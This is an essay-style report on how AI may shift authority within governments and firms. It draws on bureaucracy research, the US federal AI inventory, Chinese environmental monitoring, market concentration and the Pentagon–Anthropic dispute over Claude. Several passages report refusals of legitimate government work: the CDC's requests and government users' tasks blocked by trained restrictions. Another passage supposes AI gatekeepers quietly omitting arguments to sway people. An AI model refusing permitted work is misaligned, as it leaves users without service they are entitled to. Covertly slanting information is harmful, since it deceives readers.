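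Purchasing officers gained authority here because the experiment gave it to them. AI could make the recommended arrangement cheaper by checking every invoice afterwards. It could equally approve purchases in seconds beforehand, which would remove the delay without giving officers any more authority. We can't tell from the experiment which would save more, because its auditors were people and much of the problem with them was that they were slow.

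### From the official to the system designer

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a different shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which drew on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials who dealt with the public once had wide discretion, because general rules never fit every case exactly. Computers first turned many of them into "screen-level" officials, who typed facts into a program that guided the decision. In the last stage, the system handles ordinary cases by itself, and discretion belongs to the people who turn the law into software, including system designers and legal policy staff.

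Suppose a father drives at 57 km/h in a 50 km/h zone because his child is bleeding and the hospital is close. A police officer who stopped him could see the child and wave him on. A clerk reviewing camera photographs would not see the child, but might have a code for emergencies. In a fully automated system, a camera reads the number plate, a computer finds the owner, and the fine arrives by post without any official having considered the case.

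When a speed camera issues fines automatically, the person who answers the phone at the fines agency can explain a fine but can't cancel it. The driver can appeal, and an official or a judge may cancel that one fine. The ministry official who sets the speed that triggers the camera has far more power. If 40,000 of the year's 200,000 fines are for driving at 56 or 57 km/h, a threshold of 58 would have prevented all of them. A programmer also decides how many fines drivers get when she makes the system count two photographs taken a minute apart as two offences, though she may consider this a technical detail.

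In this example, authority has moved from thousands of police officers to a few people, most of them probably in a national agency. That is centralization, but the minister may not gain authority from it. The minister formally controls the threshold but may never hear about the two photographs.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that make huge numbers of routine legal decisions. Capable AI would extend the argument to cases that older software could not handle, such as a benefit claim that depends on a doctor's letter. It might also read the father's explanation and cancel his fine, which could restore the individual hearing that automation took away. The police officer's discretion would not return to her but would belong to whoever told the AI what counts as an emergency.

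### What the US inventory records

The US federal inventory counts uses of AI, not decisions, so a research tool with ten users counts the same as a system that sorts a million claims. About 9% of the 3,611 uses listed have ended. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the inventory, exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report many common commercial products together instead of listing each use.

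Even the growth rate of reported federal AI use is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise from 1,757 use cases in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it had changed what it reported, not how much AI it used.

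The 445 "high-impact" entries are more relevant to authority. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences. The Biden administration's test was broader and covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact entries, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner.

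The narrower test can miss the cases in which real authority has moved, because an agency can say that an official who signs every decision is the basis for it even if she always follows the AI. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier class, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether AI was part of the decision at all.

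Among deployed uses for which the inventory indicates who built the system, contractors were involved in 72%. If Bovens and Zouridis are right, some discretion may have gone to companies outside the government, though a company that builds a system does not necessarily choose its settings. Agencies should also describe how they test and monitor high-impact systems and how people can appeal, but Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information.

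A few entries in the inventory look like early versions of the presidential control that Rozenshtein forecasts. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds social programmes, uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. A senior OMB official has suggested using AI more widely to keep agencies' work in line with "presidential intent". These tools help the White House apply its priorities to individual grants, which moves authority towards the centre. Programme officers keep more authority if they may overrule the AI's flags than if they must cancel the money for any grant it flags, but the inventory does not show how often flags are overruled.

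### Do officials follow the advice?

A child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its staff a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what staff did when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The tool changed what staff decided, but they followed it less often when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Staff therefore kept some real authority, though the approval rule gave part of the formal authority to their supervisors.

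*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms because they took part soon after a national scandal in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory one to look for childcare-benefit fraud.

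Neither result is a safe guide to much better AI. The hotline staff had heard the caller, so they could tell when a crude score made no sense. They would find it harder to spot the rare mistake of a system that had read the whole file and could give a persuasive reason for its advice.

### Local officials and Beijing

China's central government judges local officials partly by statistics that those officials once helped to produce. In the 2010s it replaced local reporting of air pollution with automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared each city's readings just before and after the change. Reported levels of one kind of dust jumped by 35% and stayed higher. The earlier figures had been too low, since the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Local officials kept their formal powers but lost some control over what the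 central government knew.

A water-quality station detects only the pollution that enters the river upstream of it, and *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) shows that local officials exploited this. They enforced the rules more strictly on factories just upstream of a station. As a result, those factories discharged over 57% less organic pollution, by a standard measure, than factories just downstream, and were over 24% less productive. Beijing had gained control of the readings, but local officials still chose which factories to regulate strictly. Better analysis of the station's data would not reveal the pollution downstream, but AI that could also search satellite images or factory records might.

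In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied control over citizens by combining records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. After local unrest, authorities bought more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new software for both government and commercial customers.

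This is evidence that AI has already strengthened a state against its people, and systems that can interpret more of the footage would probably strengthen it further. It does not show that Beijing gained authority over its local officials. A city police force that buys its own cameras may become better at suppressing protests and also less dependent on help from higher levels of government, unless Beijing can see the footage too.

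## Whether AI favours large firms and gives them political power

Centralising decisions within a firm, as when a café chain moves them all to headquarters, does not in itself give the firm more influence over the law. Changes inside firms would concentrate political power only if AI made some firms much larger than others and those firms used their size to gain influence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think both could happen, and point to industries that have already become more concentrated.

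### The growth of large firms

In the 1970s the four largest US retailers made less than 15% of the country's retail sales. The top four now make over 40%, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the whole private sector, the top four firms' share has risen much less, by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

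Some firms have grown by buying others. In 2002, 43% of private-equity buyouts were "add-on" deals, in which an investor buys a company to combine with one it already owns. By 2020 the share was almost 72%, and investors had used these deals to build chains of optometrists and car washes. Better information technology may make such chains easier to run, but cheap borrowing could also explain the purchases.

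National concentration can rise without reducing local competition. In an invented example, 100 towns each have three independent cafés with equal sales, so the four largest firms have 1.3% of national sales. If four chains replace the independents and each opens one café in every town, the top four firms have 100%, but each town has four competing cafés instead of three. Something similar has happened in American retailing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Smith and Ocampo's finding that most of the rise in national concentration since 1990 came from retailers expanding into new areas.

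Customers in these towns may be better off, so national concentration is a poor measure of harm to them. It is a better measure of potential political power, because the heads of four chains would agree on what to ask of the government more easily than 300 café owners would.

### How much information technology contributed

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, which found that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger and that concentration rises with this investment. They also cite the economist James Bessen's finding that large investments in software predict later gains in market share. Because the investment comes first, Bessen's result is more informative than a simple correlation, but a firm that expects to grow may buy software in advance.

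These studies concern earlier technology, which may have favoured large firms because it was expensive to develop. Suppose a stock-control system costs $10 million to build. A chain with 1,000 shops pays $10,000 per shop, while one with ten shops would pay $1 million per shop. If an AI company offers an equally good system for $5,000 per shop, the small chain no longer has this disadvantage. This supports Goldfarb's expectation that AI will spread widely, but the large chain might still get more from the AI because it has more data.

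In Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang's study, the growth was mainly in sales, not in the number of employees. Whether AI appears to favour large firms may therefore depend on how firm size is measured. Suppose AI helps 1,000 people start one-person firms with sales of $100,000 each, or $100 million in total, and helps one large company sell $1 billion more without hiring anyone. The large company's share of sales would rise, even though counting firms or employees would suggest dispersal.

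The share of small firms that use AI is also hard to interpret, because a shop owner who uses AI to write emails and a retailer that lets it set every price both count as users. Even if small firms adopted AI as fast as large ones, large firms could gain more from it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that small firms seem to have done better after some recessions, an advantage they may keep.

### Using AI without controlling it

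A small firm can make all its own decisions and still depend on the company that supplies its AI. Suppose a café owner pays $200 a month for an AI system that handles his orders and accounts, and switching to another would cost him $3,000 in fees and lost time. If he looks a year ahead, the supplier can charge him up to $250 a month more than its rivals before he has a reason to leave. If switching cost $600, the supplier could charge only $50 a month more. Competition among suppliers therefore protects him less when switching is more expensive.

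The supplier also affects what the system will do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's controls on the commercial version of Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes users agree to a policy that forbids some uses.

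These restrictions can affect legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to solve the problem. A small laboratory with the same problem is less likely to get such help than a federal agency.

An open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own computers, reduces this dependence. Its developer can't raise the price of a copy that a firm already has, or change how that copy behaves. But the firm needs the computers and staff to run it, and the best open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed models. The smaller that gap, the less capability a firm gives up by leaving a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

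### How economic power becomes political power

A large firm has more reason to lobby than many small ones with the same total sales. Suppose a change in the law would bring an industry $50 million. A single firm with the whole market would profit from spending anything less than that on lobbying. If 1,000 equal firms shared the market, each would gain $50,000 and would prefer the others to pay for the campaign. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite economic models that predict this kind of influence. But small firms can lobby through trade associations, and large firms may want different laws from one another.

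They also cite the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who in 2014 compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed US policy changes with what the government did. Policy followed the wishes of affluent people and organized interest groups, while average citizens had almost no independent influence.

Critics of the study point out that affluent and average Americans usually want the same things. If they agree on 90 of 100 proposals, only the other ten can show whose wishes count, and average citizens will often get what they want whether or not they have influence. Omar Bashir, who re-examined the study in 2015, argued that its method tends to underestimate average citizens' influence. The study also used people at the 90th percentile of income to represent the affluent, and they are more likely to be well-paid professionals than owners of large companies. It therefore gives some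 evidence of unequal influence, but it doesn't show that a firm's political power rises with its market share.

AI companies could also influence what people know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI systems that search, summarize and select information to become gatekeepers of public debate. A company might use that position to favour a law it wants, and users would struggle to notice if the AI left out one side's best argument. Unlike the power to lobby, this power depends on how many people get their information from the company, so a supermarket chain with the same sales would not have it.

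Political power could also concentrate if AI makes governments and firms need people less. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay of that name, by analogy with countries where oil revenue makes rulers less dependent on their citizens. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages, so it has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay the $80 instead, a strike threatens much less of the government's income, and schools do less to increase it.

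Brynjolfsson and Hitzig class the essay among the more speculative work on AI and centralization. The argument is weaker for established democracies, whose leaders need votes even if they don't need workers' taxes. Norway, for instance, has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues. The argument also doesn't establish who would gain power. A government that depends on three AI companies for most of its revenue might have to do what they want, but if it could tax or seize them at will, the government would hold the power.

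### What voters learn at work

Even where leaders need votes, elections restrain them only if voters can tell good policies from bad ones. Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, models how AI could affect that ability by changing people's jobs. A port, for example, needs specialists in customs inspections, ship loading and inland transport. It also needs coordinators who understand how the three fit together, since a customs delay can leave a ship waiting at its berth and a train without its cargo. The specialists can work faster if someone else coordinates.

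The model measures how much coordination a job needs by the chance that two pieces of the required knowledge, drawn at random, come from different fields. If *p*ₖ is the share from field *k*, this is

1 − Σ*p*ₖ².

If one level of coordinators connects three groups of specialists in equal fields, coordination takes two-thirds as much work as the fields themselves, or 40% of all the work.

Each worker can learn only a fixed amount. Suppose there are three fields, and a specialist knows everything about one and nothing about the others, while a coordinator knows a third of each. The three kinds of specialist understand, on average, a third of a proposal to change inspection rules, and so does the coordinator. A proposal to expand the port requires all three fields together. If a voter understands such a proposal only as well as she knows her weakest field, the specialists understand none of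 it and the coordinator still understands a third.

In Bonomi's model, two candidates choose how much effort to put into designing policies that benefit everyone equally. They put in more effort when voters on average understand policies better, because voters are then more likely to notice a better policy. But firms pay workers for what their knowledge adds to production, and no single firm gains from making the electorate better informed. The most productive arrangement can therefore make workers too specialized for democracy to work well.

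AI can make this better or worse. The figures below extend the port example, assuming that workers are equally fast and that the port keeps everyone AI doesn't replace.

| What AI takes over | Specialists | Coordinators | Average understanding of the port expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 13% |
| 30 specialists' work | 30 | 40 | 19% |
| 30 coordinators' work | 60 | 10 | 5% |

Bonomi finds that firms may automate coordination even when automating specialists' work would be better for society. If replacing the port's coordinators saved $1.01 million and replacing its specialists saved $1 million, the port would replace the coordinators. Block's plan to have AI do much of its middle managers' work may be an example, although some of its remaining employees would work on problems that cut across teams.

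Giving better-informed people more votes does not always solve the problem, because some policies benefit some groups more than others. When candidates decide which groups get public money, they offer more to groups that will notice. Giving coordinators more votes would then bring them more spending at everyone else's expense. Coordinators might also keep their analysis of a policy private, because explaining it would lead specialists to demand a larger share. In these cases, it can be better to teach specialists about other fields without changing their jobs.

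The evidence so far supports only the step of the argument linking people's jobs to what they know. In a Dutch survey, workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when the questions matched what they knew from their jobs. In a European Central Bank survey, people with supervisory or strategic responsibilities knew more about inflation. Bonomi notes that neither result establishes causation or tests the effect on elections. People also learn about policy outside work, and an AI system could explain the port expansion to a customs specialist in an evening. That would reduce the problem in the model, but the specialist would depend on the AI's supplier for an honest explanation.

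### Who decides how the Pentagon uses Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government and a supplier can each try to control how AI is used. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote the existing laws.

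In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He threatened to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk unless it agreed within three days to supply Claude without its restrictions. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so, which would have meant treating the same company as essential to national security.

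Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cut off or suspended access within days. These agencies had been free to use Claude, and the order took that choice away from them. This was a clear case of centralization within the government, and it did not require AI.

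Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The judge also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in one of the laws, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system.

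On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a system (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI.

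The courts also emphasized different kinds of control. The California ruling relied on evidence that once the Pentagon has Claude, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed restrictions, which existed only in the contract. The D.C. Circuit emphasized that Anthropic trains Claude before delivery not to do certain things. It noted that this training had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A supplier can therefore influence decisions through training even after it loses access to the system.

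Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at a hearing in May, one of the judges who later ruled for the government called the model "a fundamental black box". But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it. Testing can find many unwanted refusals, though it can't cover every situation that might arise in a war.

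Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The argument is reasonable for operations in progress. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had proposed that the military call it in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. That would have given the company formal authority over some urgent military decisions.

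This is an argument for choosing another supplier, which the California judge agreed the Pentagon may do. It is weaker grounds for stopping the Treasury from using Claude, or for forbidding a military contractor to use it in unrelated work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

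Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. After the California decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

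Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was set to move all its classified AI work to other systems by October. Because the Pentagon had other suppliers, Anthropic could refuse to take part in some uses of AI but could not prevent them.

A supplier with no close rival would have more power. Even after the ban, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The government's need for a particular model can therefore limit how far it will punish the company that makes it. But if the Pentagon can always find a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses", the limits on military AI will depend on what Congress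 makes unlawful.
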